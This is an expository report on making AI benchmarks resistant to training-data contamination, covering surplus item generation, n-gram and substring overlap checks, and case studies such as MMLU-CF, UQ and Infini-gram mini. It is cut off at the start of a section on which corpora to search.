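# Building contamination-resistant AI benchmarks by making surplus items and filtering out those already in known text

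## What contamination is and why benchmark builders make surplus items

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI models. It consists of a set of items, each a question or task with a reference answer, and a rule for scoring the model's responses. Researchers treat the score as evidence of a skill they cannot observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning. In GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, the model reads a short problem, writes an answer, and earns a point if the answer matches the reference exactly. The score is good evidence of skill only if the model has to work the problems out.

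Language models learn from very large bodies of text, called training corpora, and developers take much of that text from the public web. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, trained on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in its main training phase. That much text probably includes some benchmark questions. An item is contaminated for a particular model if the model's training text included the item or text that reveals its answer, so the same item can be contaminated for one model but not another.

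Suppose a benchmark contains this problem: "A ferry leaves harbour with 212 passengers. At the first island, 57 get off and 31 get on. At the second, half of those aboard get off. How many remain?" The answer is 93. A teacher copies the problem to a class blog with a worked solution, and a year later a web crawler collects the blog for a training corpus. A model trained on that corpus may reach 93 by doing the arithmetic or by reproducing the memorized answer, and it gets the point either way. If 212 is changed to 218, the right answer becomes 96, and a model that had only memorized the blog's answer would get it wrong.

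Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare this with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one of whom had seen the answer key. They define contamination broadly, as answer-related information that reaches the system by some route other than the ability the test is meant to measure, and they list five such routes. The training data may contain the item in any wording, the document its writer drew on, or, if the item asks for a forecast, news of the outcome. The type of problem may also be so common in training that the model can skip the intended reasoning, and a model with web access may look up the answer during the test. The narrower definition used here covers the item and any text that gives away its answer, including a leaked source document that contains the answer. It excludes answers found during the test, because no search of training text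 could reveal those.

Text can give an item away to different degrees. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, uses a language model to compare each question with passages that might contain it and assign one of four grades: the question appears with its correct answer, the question appears without the correct answer, the passage contains information that could be used to work out the answer, or there is no match. The teacher's blog falls in the first and worst grade. A homework sheet that printed the ferry problem without a solution would fall in the second.

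Benchmark items get into corpora in several ways. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search engine for web-scale text, traces its examples to four causes. Some benchmarks took their items from the internet, as with the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Some items happen to match an existing online source. Other benchmarks and quizzes borrow items, and blogs and papers quote them as illustrations. *K2-Horizon* adds synthetic training data built from benchmark problems and public datasets that include the test portion of a benchmark. Only items taken from the internet and coincidental matches can be present in corpora before a new benchmark comes out, so those are mostly what a builder can hope to find while making one.

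Contamination inflates some models' scores more than others. Researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1K, a new set of problems matching GSM8K in style and difficulty, and compared models on both. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites accuracy drops of up to 13% on the new problems for model families such as Mistral. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, notes that some frontier models did about equally well on both sets, and that the comparison does not rule out every explanation other than contamination for the drops.

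### Cleaning the corpus, cleaning the benchmark, probing the model

People use the word "decontamination" loosely, and it helps to keep apart who is removing what.

Model developers remove benchmark text from their training data. The K2-Horizon team searched every training document for runs of eight consecutive tokens that also appear in benchmark items (a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens is an n-gram). It extended each match token by token, scored the overlap, and deleted the whole document if the score reached 0.85. This removed 88,625 documents. The team scanned for 208 benchmarks but deleted matches only for the 18 on which it reports results, and it acknowledges that the search will miss paraphrased or translated items. It adapted its matching tool from one made by the Allen Institute for AI, which removed matches for the benchmarks in its own evaluation suite. According to *Olmo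 3* (2025), the institute concentrated on the later stages of training, where earlier research suggests that memorisation is strongest.

A benchmark builder controls none of this, and no removal list today includes a benchmark that will come out next year. Even when only a small share of a large corpus matches any benchmark, a single test can have many matches. In no K2-Horizon dataset did more than 0.026% of documents match a benchmark, yet MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accounted for 117,227 matches between a document and an item.

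Builders can instead remove exposed items from the benchmark and leave the training data unchanged. This report covers that practice. To find exposed items, builders run an overlap check, which flags any item that resembles text on the web or in a reference corpus. A reference corpus is a searchable collection of text that stands in for the training data, which is secret for most commercial models.

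The two operations are easy to confuse because they share tools. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) notes that developers and evaluators use n-gram matching both to remove samples from benchmarks and to remove data from training corpora. A single experiment may need both. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), which studies how the choice of training text affects scores, removed benchmark overlap from the training pool and then re-scored its models without the overlapping items to rule out contamination as the cause of an improvement. Al-Lawati and colleagues introduce filtering as a way to drop exposed samples from a benchmark, but the paragraph under that heading is about removing benchmark samples from pretraining corpora.

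Finally, auditors can test a finished model for signs of memorisation. This needs no access to the training data, but each test covers only one model and usually happens after the benchmark has been built. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) ask a model to predict selected words of a document twice, once without extra context and once after reading related documents from the same collection. The extra context tends to improve predictions on unfamiliar text and worsen them on memorised text. On 11 open models with known training data, the method distinguished seen collections from unseen ones with a score of 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. It did much worse on five frontier models that the team could reach only through public interfaces. The results for two Claude models were unreliable, and for Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, text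 that the team expected them to have seen scored close to text from 2026. Lau and colleagues conclude that such outside evidence cannot prove that a developer used specific data.

A clean result is also hard to interpret. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests whether recent models can reproduce items from 20 benchmarks, and cautions that finding no match for a benchmark does not prove that the training data excluded it. Ulurmak and Kurban extend this caution to every kind of detection, saying that a report of "no contamination detected" is only as reliable as the method and the tester's access.

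### Two meanings of "contamination-resistant"

In this report's title, "contamination-resistant" describes a benchmark whose builder screened the items during construction so that few of them appear in text that models are likely to have read. Other writers use the term for related ideas about how to build benchmarks. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to newly generated problems, on the grounds that a new problem should be less exposed to contamination even if its source material was in the training data.

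Al-Lawati and colleagues use "contamination-resistant" differently, to describe a dataset whose questions a model can answer but cannot learn from. A Transformer, the design behind most language models, converts a prompt into stored intermediate numbers before answering and can continue from those numbers without the original words, but ordinary training needs the words. They therefore propose that the builder publish a representative sample of the questions as plain text and, for the rest, release only the numbers and the reference answers. For this to work, recovering the text from the numbers must be impractical, the model must answer about as it would have answered the plain question, and the builder must have a way to translate the numbers from one model to another.

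The scheme is a proposal with acknowledged open problems. Attackers can reconstruct prompts from the stored numbers in some older model designs, and the scheme covers only Transformers. Storage is also inconvenient, since 100,000 tokens of questions take 50 gigabytes for one small model before compression and about 350 megabytes after. If the scheme worked, though, the withheld questions would stay protected after release. Screening gives no such protection, because it only checks whether items were in the searched text on the day of the search, and the surviving items are ordinary sentences that anyone can copy.

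### From vetting to surplus

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review in which 29 experts assessed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, recommends that builders check items for contamination when they create a benchmark, especially if the dataset is already public or a language model wrote the examples. Both conditions are common. In the review's sample, 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier ones and 31.2% included items generated by language models, with some doing both. Model-written items are probably a risk because a model asked for a new question can return one from its training data, perhaps with the names changed, and the builder has no reason to recognise it.

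Their checklist asks builders to do three things:

- implement tests for contamination and apply them to the benchmark;
- keep some items back, so that uncontaminated evaluation can continue later;
- investigate whether the source materials, or similar data, were already in common training corpora.

For GSM8K they would add a canary string, a unique marker that lets a cooperative developer find and drop any document containing it.

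The checklist doesn't cover what to do about items that fail. A builder can delete them, but that may leave too few items to tell similar models apart and cover the benchmark's subject. Under the surplus strategy, the builder makes or collects more candidate items than the benchmark needs, checks every one, and fills the benchmark from those that pass.

Making surplus items is familiar from quality control, which also removes candidates. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial knowledge, began with 48,604 generated questions, lost 5,322 to automated and manual checks of validity and quality, and kept 43,282. Its survival rate, the share of candidates that pass a filter, was 89%. A filter for exposure removes more items in addition to those lost to quality control.

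### What the strategy assumes

An overlap check can miss contaminated items or flag uncontaminated ones. The detection rate is the share of contaminated items that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of uncontaminated items that it flags. Users of the finished benchmark care about residual contamination, which is the share of contaminated items among those that passed.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates are contaminated. The check flags 80 of them (a detection rate of 80%) and 45 of the 900 clean ones (a false-positive rate of 5%). Removing the flagged items leaves 875 candidates, 20 of them contaminated, so residual contamination is a little over 2%. If more of the original pool were contaminated, the same check would leave more contaminated items. The main difficulty is that a real builder does not know how many of the 1,000 were contaminated.

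With those terms in place, the strategy can be written out as an argument. Its conclusion is that a score on the finished benchmark reflects ability and owes little to remembered items. It rests on five premises:

1. The corpora the builder searches resemble the data that developers really train on.
2. The check flags the exposed items, including those known in other words.
3. Discarding the flagged items does not change what the test measures.
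4. The builder can afford to replace them.
5. The surviving items stay unexposed for as long as people use the benchmark.

All five have to hold, at least roughly. If a good check searches the wrong corpus, it will pass items whether or not they are contaminated. If exposed items differ from the rest, say because they cover the best-known parts of a subject, removing them could leave a clean test of something slightly different. Replacements have to go through the same check, so builders need to make extra candidates to allow for those that fail. A benchmark that was clean at release may also be contaminated for a model trained two years later.

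The following sections test each premise against the evidence. Satisfying one premise can also make another harder to satisfy. A stricter check catches more exposed items but usually discards more clean ones too, so the builder has to pay for a larger pool and worry more about what the discarded items had in common.

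## Where the surplus items come from and how many survive

A builder can get candidate items by collecting published questions, having a language model write questions from documents, or commissioning experts. The source largely determines how many candidates are exposed before any check and how many the builder can reasonably discard.

### How exposed each kind of item is to begin with

Collected questions are easy to get in large numbers, but they start out the most exposed, because a crawler gathering training text can find the same public pages, which usually include the answers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models, describes a search of their post-training data, the smaller set of examples that refines a model after its main training, for questions from 30 published benchmarks. The developers found matches for 1,808 questions, or 6.0%, in 22 of the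 benchmarks. They counted paraphrases and leaked answers as well as copies, and they removed the training samples involved. A model's main training text is far larger and less carefully chosen, so it probably contains a larger share of the published questions.

Model-written items can be exposed through their wording or their source. The wording is mostly new. In *League of LLMs* (2025), a scheme in which models test one another, the generated mathematics questions shared on average 5.11% of their five-word runs with 9,322 questions from well-known benchmarks, and the programming questions shared 5.90% with 1,219. Stock phrases such as "what is the value of" probably explain some of this overlap. But an average can hide copies, since it would also be about 5% if one question in twenty were a verbatim copy and the rest shared nothing. The comparison also covered only benchmarks, not the wider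 web.

The source is usually the bigger worry, because most builders give the model public documents to write from. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same pipeline to both new and public records of AI agents at work. The resulting benchmark, Taste-Bench, asks which of two directions turned out better at a point where an agent had a choice. Its 390 engineering questions come from 2,677 records that the team collected by running the agents themselves, so no earlier corpus could contain those records. Its 112 research questions come from 1,132 agent runs that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already made public, so a crawler could have collected them before the benchmark was built.

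Questions commissioned from experts should be the least likely to appear in existing text. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked specialists for difficult, original questions that a quick web search could not answer. They released 2,500 and kept a private set as well. A truly new question cannot be in an older corpus, but an expert may adapt a textbook exercise, or half remember one, and a reviewer may not recognise it. Commissioning is also expensive. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, note that Humanity's Last Exam needed a $500,000 prize pool. Few builders could afford to commission several times as many questions as they intend to use.

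This ordering is an expectation based on how the items are made. Confirming it would require running the same overlap check on pools of all three kinds.

### MMLU-CF: 2.7 million questions, 20,000 kept

The most ambitious collected pool is the one Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built for *MMLU-CF*, their intended "contamination-free" replacement for MMLU. They used a set of rules to extract 2.7 million multiple-choice questions with answers from more than 200 billion documents on public websites. The questions came from over 3,000 web domains. Zhao and colleagues regarded this variety as a first precaution against exposure, but it helps only if crawlers missed many of those sites.

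Cleaning reduced the pool to 1.66 million. It removed duplicates, very short questions, questions without exactly four options and text with non-English characters, among other things.

The next cut was much larger. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated every question for difficulty from 0 to 9, and the team sampled 50,000 so that their ratings followed a bell curve centred on 6. The team wanted a harder test than MMLU, because GPT-4o had rated nearly a third of MMLU's questions below 4. The team also balanced the subjects, spread the sample over many sites and preferred questions that came with explanations.

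Three models then reviewed the 50,000 questions for quality and harmful content, scoring each from 1 to 5. From those with an average above 4, the team built a secret test set of 10,000 questions and a public validation set of the same size. Together, the two sets make up 0.7% of the questions originally extracted.

None of these stages searched a corpus for the candidates. The deduplication compared candidates with each other, and a later check looked for questions that appeared in both the test and validation sets. The last stage, which Zhao and colleagues call contamination-free processing, discarded nothing. It reworded each question, shuffled the options and, half the time, replaced one option with "None of the other choices". Rewording may make a memorised answer harder to use, but it doesn't remove the original page from any corpus that contains it.

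All 2.7 million candidates came from public web pages, so a thorough web search should have flagged every one, leaving none for the benchmark. A smaller reference corpus would have let some through, but other crawlers could still have found those on the open web.

### Why the drop from 88.0% to 73.4% is not a measure of contamination

GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the MMLU-CF test set. Zhao and colleagues treat the difference as a sign that their benchmark is both harder and free of contamination. Their experiment, which applied the changes one after another, shows why the effects of difficulty and contamination need to be separated.

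| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0 | 71.4 | 68.1 |
| MMLU-CF, before any change | 79.8 | 65.3 | 63.8 |
| Reworded | 78.6 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| Reworded and shuffled | 77.9 | 62.8 | 61.8 |
| Reworded, shuffled, one option sometimes replaced | 73.4 | 58.2 | 57.1 |

GPT-4o's score drops 14.6 points in total, and 8.2 of those points were lost before anyone altered a question. The 8.2-point drop comes from comparing two different sets of questions, one of which the team had deliberately made harder, so a drop would be likely even if no model had ever seen MMLU. Memorised MMLU answers may well account for some of it, but the experiment cannot measure how much.

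Including "None of the other choices" among the options lowered the model's score by another 4.5 points. This makes a question harder for anyone, because picking the most plausible option is no longer enough. The other two models lost 4.6 and 4.7 points at the same step. These similar losses seem more likely to come from the harder format than from all three models having memorised the same amount of text.

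The remaining 1.9 points come from rewording and shuffling, the only changes that should not affect difficulty. If this small loss does reflect memory, it is of the web questions that went into MMLU-CF, since those are the questions that changed. The loss would then be evidence of contamination in the new pool, not in MMLU. Clumsy rewording could also cause a loss of that size.

Zhao and colleagues give more direct evidence that MMLU is contaminated. In their example, models given only an MMLU question reproduced its answer options exactly. Models would be unlikely to do this without having seen the item, but the example doesn't show how much of the 88.0% score comes from memorization.

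### UQ: old, public questions without known answers

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with a pool of similar size but kept far less of it. It collected about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites, where users answer each other's questions. Simple rules reduced these to 33,916. A question had to be at least two years old, have no answers at all, and have enough views and votes to suggest that competent people had looked at it.

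In the next round, one language model attempted each question, and another judged whether the attempt was likely to be right, whether an expert could solve the problem, and whether the question was clear and had an objective answer. This left 7,685 questions. Human reviewers then chose the final 500, but for many sites they took the questions with the most votes, so most of the 7,185 left over had not failed review. Nie and colleagues plan to use this reserve to replace questions as people or models solve them.

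These questions are public, popular and at least two years old, so an overlap check that looked only for the question's wording would probably reject nearly all of them. UQ uses them anyway because there should be no answer to memorise.

The protection depends on the questions being unsolved. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that someone may have solved a question elsewhere, and that some questions may be open only because few people paid attention to them. They reduce that risk by preferring questions with many views and votes, and they look for such cases when they examine the models' answers. Searching for leaked solutions in advance would be difficult because the builder doesn't know what the solution looks like.

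The missing answers also make scoring difficult. An automated screen passed at least one model's answer for 144 of the 500 questions. By September 2025, people had checked 91 of those questions and confirmed a correct answer for only 10. Most builders need a reference answer for every item, so they cannot use unanswered questions to avoid contamination.

### Model-written pools lose much less

For *IndustrialKnowEval*, a model wrote four questions from each of 12,151 passages, and 89% of the questions survived. Automated checks removed 3,100 for faults such as bad formatting or a reference answer that could not be traced to the passage. Human reviewers removed another 2,222. Of the questions that survived, 7,266 did so only after people revised them. Without those revisions, the survival rate would have been about 74%.

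No items were removed for contamination, but one rule probably removed some of the items most sensitive to it. Reviewers discarded 745 questions (1.5% of the pool) that a model could answer only with access to the source document, such as one about the efficiency that an experiment measured in a prototype transformer. The reason was that such questions test retrieval rather than industrial knowledge, but they are also the questions on which having read the document during training would help most.

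The builders checked for contamination only after the set was complete. Because all their source documents are public, they tested whether 18 models were reproducing them. In 188,719 written answers, an average of 0.09% of the n-grams also occurred in the source passage, compared with 9.6% for the reference answers. The models were evidently not copying the passages, but they may still have been trained on them and restated the facts in different words. This is partly acceptable in a test of knowledge, because the knowledge has to come from somewhere, but it would matter more in a test of reasoning if the passage already contained the conclusion.

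Other pools written by models show similar losses. *LG-Bench* (2026), a life-sciences benchmark, began with 13,250 questions. A committee of models removed 2,653, and experts removed 397 more, over half of them because they had little to do with the field. In the corporate finance part of *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, filtering reduced 800 candidates to 685, and 104 of the 115 removed were near-duplicates of other candidates. A model that writes hundreds of questions on one subject repeats itself, so the raw count overstates how many different items the builder has.

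| Benchmark | Candidates | Kept | Survival rate | Largest cause of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UQ, Nie and colleagues | about 3,000,000 | 500 | 0.02% | too recent, or too few views and votes |
| MMLU-CF, Zhao and colleagues | 2,700,000 | 20,000 | 0.7% | selection for difficulty and balance |
| Taste-Bench, Pan and colleagues | 4,657 | 502 | 10.8% | answer too easy to guess, or label uncertain |
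| *LG-Bench* | 13,250 | 10,200 | 77% | rejection by a committee of models |
| Corporate finance, *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* | 800 | 685 | 86% | near-duplicates within the pool |
| *IndustrialKnowEval* | 48,604 | 43,282 | 89% | failure of automated checks |

The survival rates differ by a factor of several thousand, mostly because some builders wanted to be more selective than others. Builders can collect millions of web questions, but most are unsuitable, whereas a model writing to a template usually gets the format right. None of the losses in the table comes from a search of outside text, so a builder can't use these rates to predict how many items such a search will remove.

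### Quality filters can change the share of exposed items

A filter unrelated to contamination may still favour familiar questions. *InfoSynth* (2026) describes a system that generates programming problems from existing collections. Filtering removed 22% to 57% of the problems in four sets of about 1,000 each, and the remaining problems were less novel than the original ones. The paper's explanation is that models have memorised familiar problems and find unfamiliar ones harder to solve, so unfamiliar problems are less likely to pass the filter.

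Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are contaminated, and a filter keeps the problems a model can solve. If it keeps 80 of the contaminated candidates and half of the 900 clean ones, 530 remain and the contaminated share rises from 10% to 15%. An overlap check run afterwards then starts with a more contaminated pool than the builder thought.

Filtering for difficulty tends to remove questions whose answers models have memorised, along with easy questions. Phan and colleagues rejected any question that leading models answered correctly before submission, and Nie and colleagues dropped questions that GPT-4o had probably got right. These rules are a poor substitute for an overlap check, because they also discard clean items that a model solved by reasoning, and they keep exposed items that the chosen models got wrong. A later model might recall the answers to those exposed items.

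### A recent date does not make an item new

Some builders try to avoid contamination by using only questions that appeared after a model's training data ends. Balunovic and colleagues test models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems come out, and argue that this eliminates the risk of contamination. They also rely on the organisers, who check that their problems are original. Seven competitions gave them only 162 problems, which leaves little room to discard any.

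Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) object in *AntiLeakBench* that a newly released question can contain old material. Exam questions and problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, may be republished or quoted, and benchmark builders who rely on the release date do not verify that the content is new. Competition organisers check for originality, but they can overlook an older problem that closely resembles a new one.

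Wu and colleagues propose instead to build items from facts that changed after a model's training data ends. Their system compares dated entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, to find values that changed. For example, after the footballer Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in July 2023, the system could ask which team he plays for and supply a Wikipedia article revised after the move. It skips cases where the value changes back to what it was before. Human checkers found at least 96% of the sampled answers and supporting articles accurate.

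This is much better evidence that the answer is new, but only for models whose training data ends before the change. Even then, the answer may already be in the training data, because transfers are often reported before they take effect. The method also works only for facts that change. Wu and colleagues leave out summarisation and programming because they cannot isolate the knowledge those tasks require, and a mathematics problem has no date on which its answer became true. For items like these, the builder still has to search older text, even when the question is new.

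## Matching the wording of items against known corpora

The usual way to search older text is to look for an item's own wording. The check has five steps:

1. Normalise the item and the corpus, so that trivial differences such as capital letters do not hide a match.
2. Cut the item into overlapping pieces, either n-grams or strings of a fixed number of characters.
3. Look up each piece in the reference corpus.
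4. Compute the share of pieces that occur there.
5. Flag the item if the share reaches a threshold.

Take the item "How many legs do three spiders and two ants have together?" The answer is 36. Suppose the corpus contains a quiz page with a worked answer to the question "How many legs do three spiders and two bees have together?" Bees have six legs too, so the page gives the item away. After normalisation the item has eleven words, which make seven 5-grams:

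| 5-gram | On the quiz page? |
|---|---|
| how many legs do three | yes |
| many legs do three spiders | yes |
| legs do three spiders and | yes |
| do three spiders and two | yes |
| three spiders and two ants | no |
| spiders and two ants have | no |
| and two ants have together | no |

Four of the seven pieces (57%) match, although the two questions differ by only one word. A rule that flags any match would catch this item, but one that requires 80% would miss it. The length of the pieces matters as much as the threshold. With 10-grams, the item has only two pieces, and both contain "ants", so the share falls to zero. Shorter pieces can still match after heavier editing, but they also match more unrelated pages.

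### Why thirteen words

The most common length for a matching run is 13 words. It goes back to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3. The model's developers searched the training text for 13-word runs that also occurred in benchmarks, and ignored runs that matched more than ten documents because most of those were stock phrases or legal boilerplate. *Downstream Task Decontamination*, the documentation for an NVIDIA data-cleaning tool, lists the same numbers as defaults, with a maximum n-gram size of 13 and a match limit of 10. *Tmax* (2026), a report on training AI agents to work in a command-line terminal, flags a training task if any 13 consecutive tokens match a benchmark. It flagged none of its own tasks and at most 0.5% of those in any other dataset it examined.

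Matching on runs of 13 words is a convention. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of mathematics problems drawn from papers on wireless communication, adopted this length without claiming it was the best. Moving from 8-word to 13-word runs cut the share of flagged test questions from 67% to under 4%.

Normalisation also varies. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training dataset, converts text to lower case and a standard character encoding, then deletes very common words before forming its 13-grams, so each run covers more of the original sentence. It also drops exam instructions and other boilerplate. Li and colleagues strip typesetting commands from equations. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination from a model's internal activity, warns that overlap figures are not directly comparable when studies use different run lengths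 and normalisation.

The definition of a match can greatly change the result. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026), a paper on how models encode different scripts, ran two checks on 35,870 sentences from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in many languages. The check found one match when a whole document had to equal the sentence, but 7,102 when a document only had to contain the sentence's first 50 characters.

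Even a basic 13-gram check can find serious leaks. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) drew a logic test and part of its training data from the same pool of puzzles. Its script skipped that pool on the assumption that it contained only test items. A later check found that 175 of the 450 logic items shared a 13-gram with the training data, and removing them changed models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points. The team then filtered the full pool, discarding 782 puzzles and keeping 544 (41%). Few builders would lose so many, because few draw their test and a model's training data from one source.

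### What Infini-gram mini measured

*Infini-gram mini* uses strings of 50 characters in place of n-grams. A new string starts at each word of the item, and the score is the share of these strings that occur in the corpus. Items scoring under 20% count as clean, those from 20% to just under 80% as suspicious, and those at 80% or more as dirty. The cut-offs come from Meta's report on its Llama 2 models.

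The spider question is 58 characters long, so it contains only two such strings. Both include "ants", so the bee version of the quiz gives a score of zero and the item counts as clean. The system is also case-sensitive. If the page had copied the question exactly except for a lowercase "h" in "how", only one string would match, and the item would count only as suspicious.

The developers searched several corpora for up to 1,000 items from each of 24 benchmarks. The corpora included the Pile, a training collection that ends in 2020; DCLM-baseline, a filtered selection of web pages that ends in 2022; and raw crawls from Common Crawl, an organisation that archives the web. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public web page, has since added more crawls. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for seven benchmarks. Each crawl's number gives its year and week.

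| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Crawl 2025-05 | Crawl 2025-18 | Crawl 2025-21 | Crawl 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 28.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.8 | 34.1 | 11.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
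| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The match rate for GSM8K went from 0.7% to 74.2% and back to 7.3% in three successive crawls. A single page that reproduces most of a benchmark could cause this kind of jump. *Infini-gram mini* traced most of the GSM8K matches in the first 2025 crawl to one dataset derived from GSM8K, and MGSM, a translated version of GSM8K, rose to 72.8% in the crawl where GSM8K peaked. A builder who searched only the crawl before the jump would have kept nearly every GSM8K item. Searching several crawls and discarding any item found in at least one of them is safer.

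Dates alone explain some of the zeros. The text in The Pile and DCLM-baseline predates AIME 2024 and GPQA, so it could contain only items that reused older wording. For reading tests, the developers searched for the passage and not the question, so SQuAD's 40.1% counts matches to its Wikipedia passages and doesn't show how many of its questions were in the corpora.

The figures partly support the idea that commissioned questions start out less exposed than collected ones. In DCLM-baseline, 28.4% of MMLU items were dirty, and many of MMLU's questions came from practice exams already online. The rate was 0.4% for GSM8K, for which hired workers wrote new problems in 2021. GSM8K's later rates show that commissioning new questions gives a benchmark little protection after release.

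The developers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read a snippet of the matching page for each dirty item to see what the two had in common. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the snippets contained the question and its correct answer in the benchmark's own form, and 10.9% contained the question alone. In the first 2025 crawl, the shares were 58% and 30.2%. Chance matches with unrelated text made up 1% of the snippets in DCLM-baseline and 3% in the crawl. Each snippet had only 850 characters, so the model would have missed answers further down the page.

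### Index the corpus or index the items

Rereading terabytes of text for every query would take too long, so either the benchmark items or the corpus needs an index, a lookup structure like the index of a book.

Infini-gram mini indexes the corpus. Once the index exists, a builder can look up any string in seconds and retrieve the surrounding text to see whether it includes the answer. This suits a builder who writes replacements in small batches and wants to check each one right away.

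*Hubble* (2025), which introduced a set of models for studying memorisation, used a similar index to discard test items. The study inserted texts into the training data a known number of times, and copies already there would have made those counts wrong. Deleting every document that contained a short test item would have removed too much training text, so the study dropped the items that already appeared verbatim. For texts longer than 40 tokens, it searched for overlapping pieces half as long as the text and removed the matching documents instead.

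Li and colleagues index the items. Their 4,027 problems contain about 311,000 distinct 13-grams, few enough to fit in one workstation's memory. The program reads the corpus once and compares each of its 12.9 billion 13-grams with this index. Every new batch of candidates requires another pass through the whole corpus, so this method works best once the full candidate pool is ready.

The choice between indexing the corpus and indexing the items also determines who has to reveal what. A company could index its private training data and let builders query it, but outsiders would learn from every answer whether a particular sentence was in the data. If the program indexes the items, the company can download a public benchmark, run the search on its own machines and publish only the number of matches. Li and colleagues released their code partly for this purpose.

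To have a company search its private data, a builder with secret items must hand over the items, or perhaps only their hashes, the short numeric codes that Li and colleagues' program stores in place of the words. If the corpus is public, the builder can keep the items secret by downloading the text and running either kind of search locally. Uploading the items to someone else's search page would disclose them.

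### Giving more weight to the parts that identify an item

A simple share of matching pieces counts every piece of an item equally, whether it comes from a stock phrase or from the one detail that makes the item recognisable. The tool that K2-Horizon adapted from the Allen Institute for AI gives different pieces different weights. *Olmo 3* explains that the tool indexes the items and extends each match in both directions until 11 n-grams have failed to match.

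Rare n-grams count for more in the overlap score. Suppose three of an item's four n-grams come from a stock opening and have a weight of 1 each, while the fourth contains an unusual name and has a weight of 5. A document that matches only the stock opening scores 3/8, or 38%, instead of the 75% it would score if all n-grams had equal weight.

The tool scores the question, the answer and any accompanying passage separately. By default the question contributes 75% of the total and the answer 25%. With a passage, the split is 70% for the question, 20% for the answer and 10% for the passage. If the question is short, some of its weight moves to the other parts, because a few matching words are weak evidence.

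The *K2-Horizon* team lengthened the n-grams for questions from the default five tokens to eight. If the team kept the default weights, a document containing all of a long question but not its answer would score 0.75, below the team's cut-off of 0.85, and stay in the training data. That is a reasonable choice for a developer, because each false alarm removes a whole document. A benchmark builder with surplus items can use a lower threshold, and has reason to, because somebody may post the answer later.

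The team removed 197,149 matches, of which about 172,000 scored 0.95 or higher, so they were close to exact copies. The cut-off of 0.85 excludes most edited copies, so this count is not evidence that edited copies are rare.

### Planted copies and items too short to test

If a search finds nothing, the items may be clean or the program may be broken. A bug stopped GPT-3's filter from working on long documents such as books, and the developers could not afford to retrain the model after discovering the bug.

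In *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) checked whether the 14,056 research-level mathematics problems they had collected as training data overlapped with five benchmarks. For each benchmark problem, their program computed the share of its 14-word runs that occurred in the collection, then repeated the search with 18-word runs. The share was zero for every problem they could test. To check that the program could detect copies, they added 71 exact copies of problems from the collection to the benchmark problems. It found all 71, each with a share of 100%.

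A benchmark builder can test the matching program by adding passages from the reference corpus to the candidate pool. If the program misses any of them, something is wrong with it. A test with exact copies gives little information about the detection rate for real leaks, which may contain typing errors or changed numbers. The builder could plant edited copies and measure how many the program finds, although the result would apply only to the kinds of edit tried.

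Short items need separate treatment. A ten-word question contains no 14-word run, so a carelessly written program would find zero matches and label the item clean. Son and colleagues instead marked such problems as impossible to evaluate. Of 1,097 benchmark problems, 19 were too short for matching on 14-word runs and 51 were too short for 18-word runs. The proportion can be much larger. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* reports that 38% of its human rights sentences had fewer than 50 characters and so were excluded from its substring search.

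Another option is to search for short items in full. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026), a benchmark for finding program code from a written description, does this for texts under 13 tokens. In one set of questions it found 46 exact matches with the training data. All were generic titles of at most 12 words, such as "Copy an array", which different people could easily have written independently. The Allen Institute's tool lowers the scores of short items unless they match perfectly, so a stock phrase that matches perfectly would still get the maximum score.

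A builder with enough surplus items can discard every item that is too short to check against the corpora. The benchmark will then have no short questions, which may matter if they test something that longer ones do not.

### Which corpora to search

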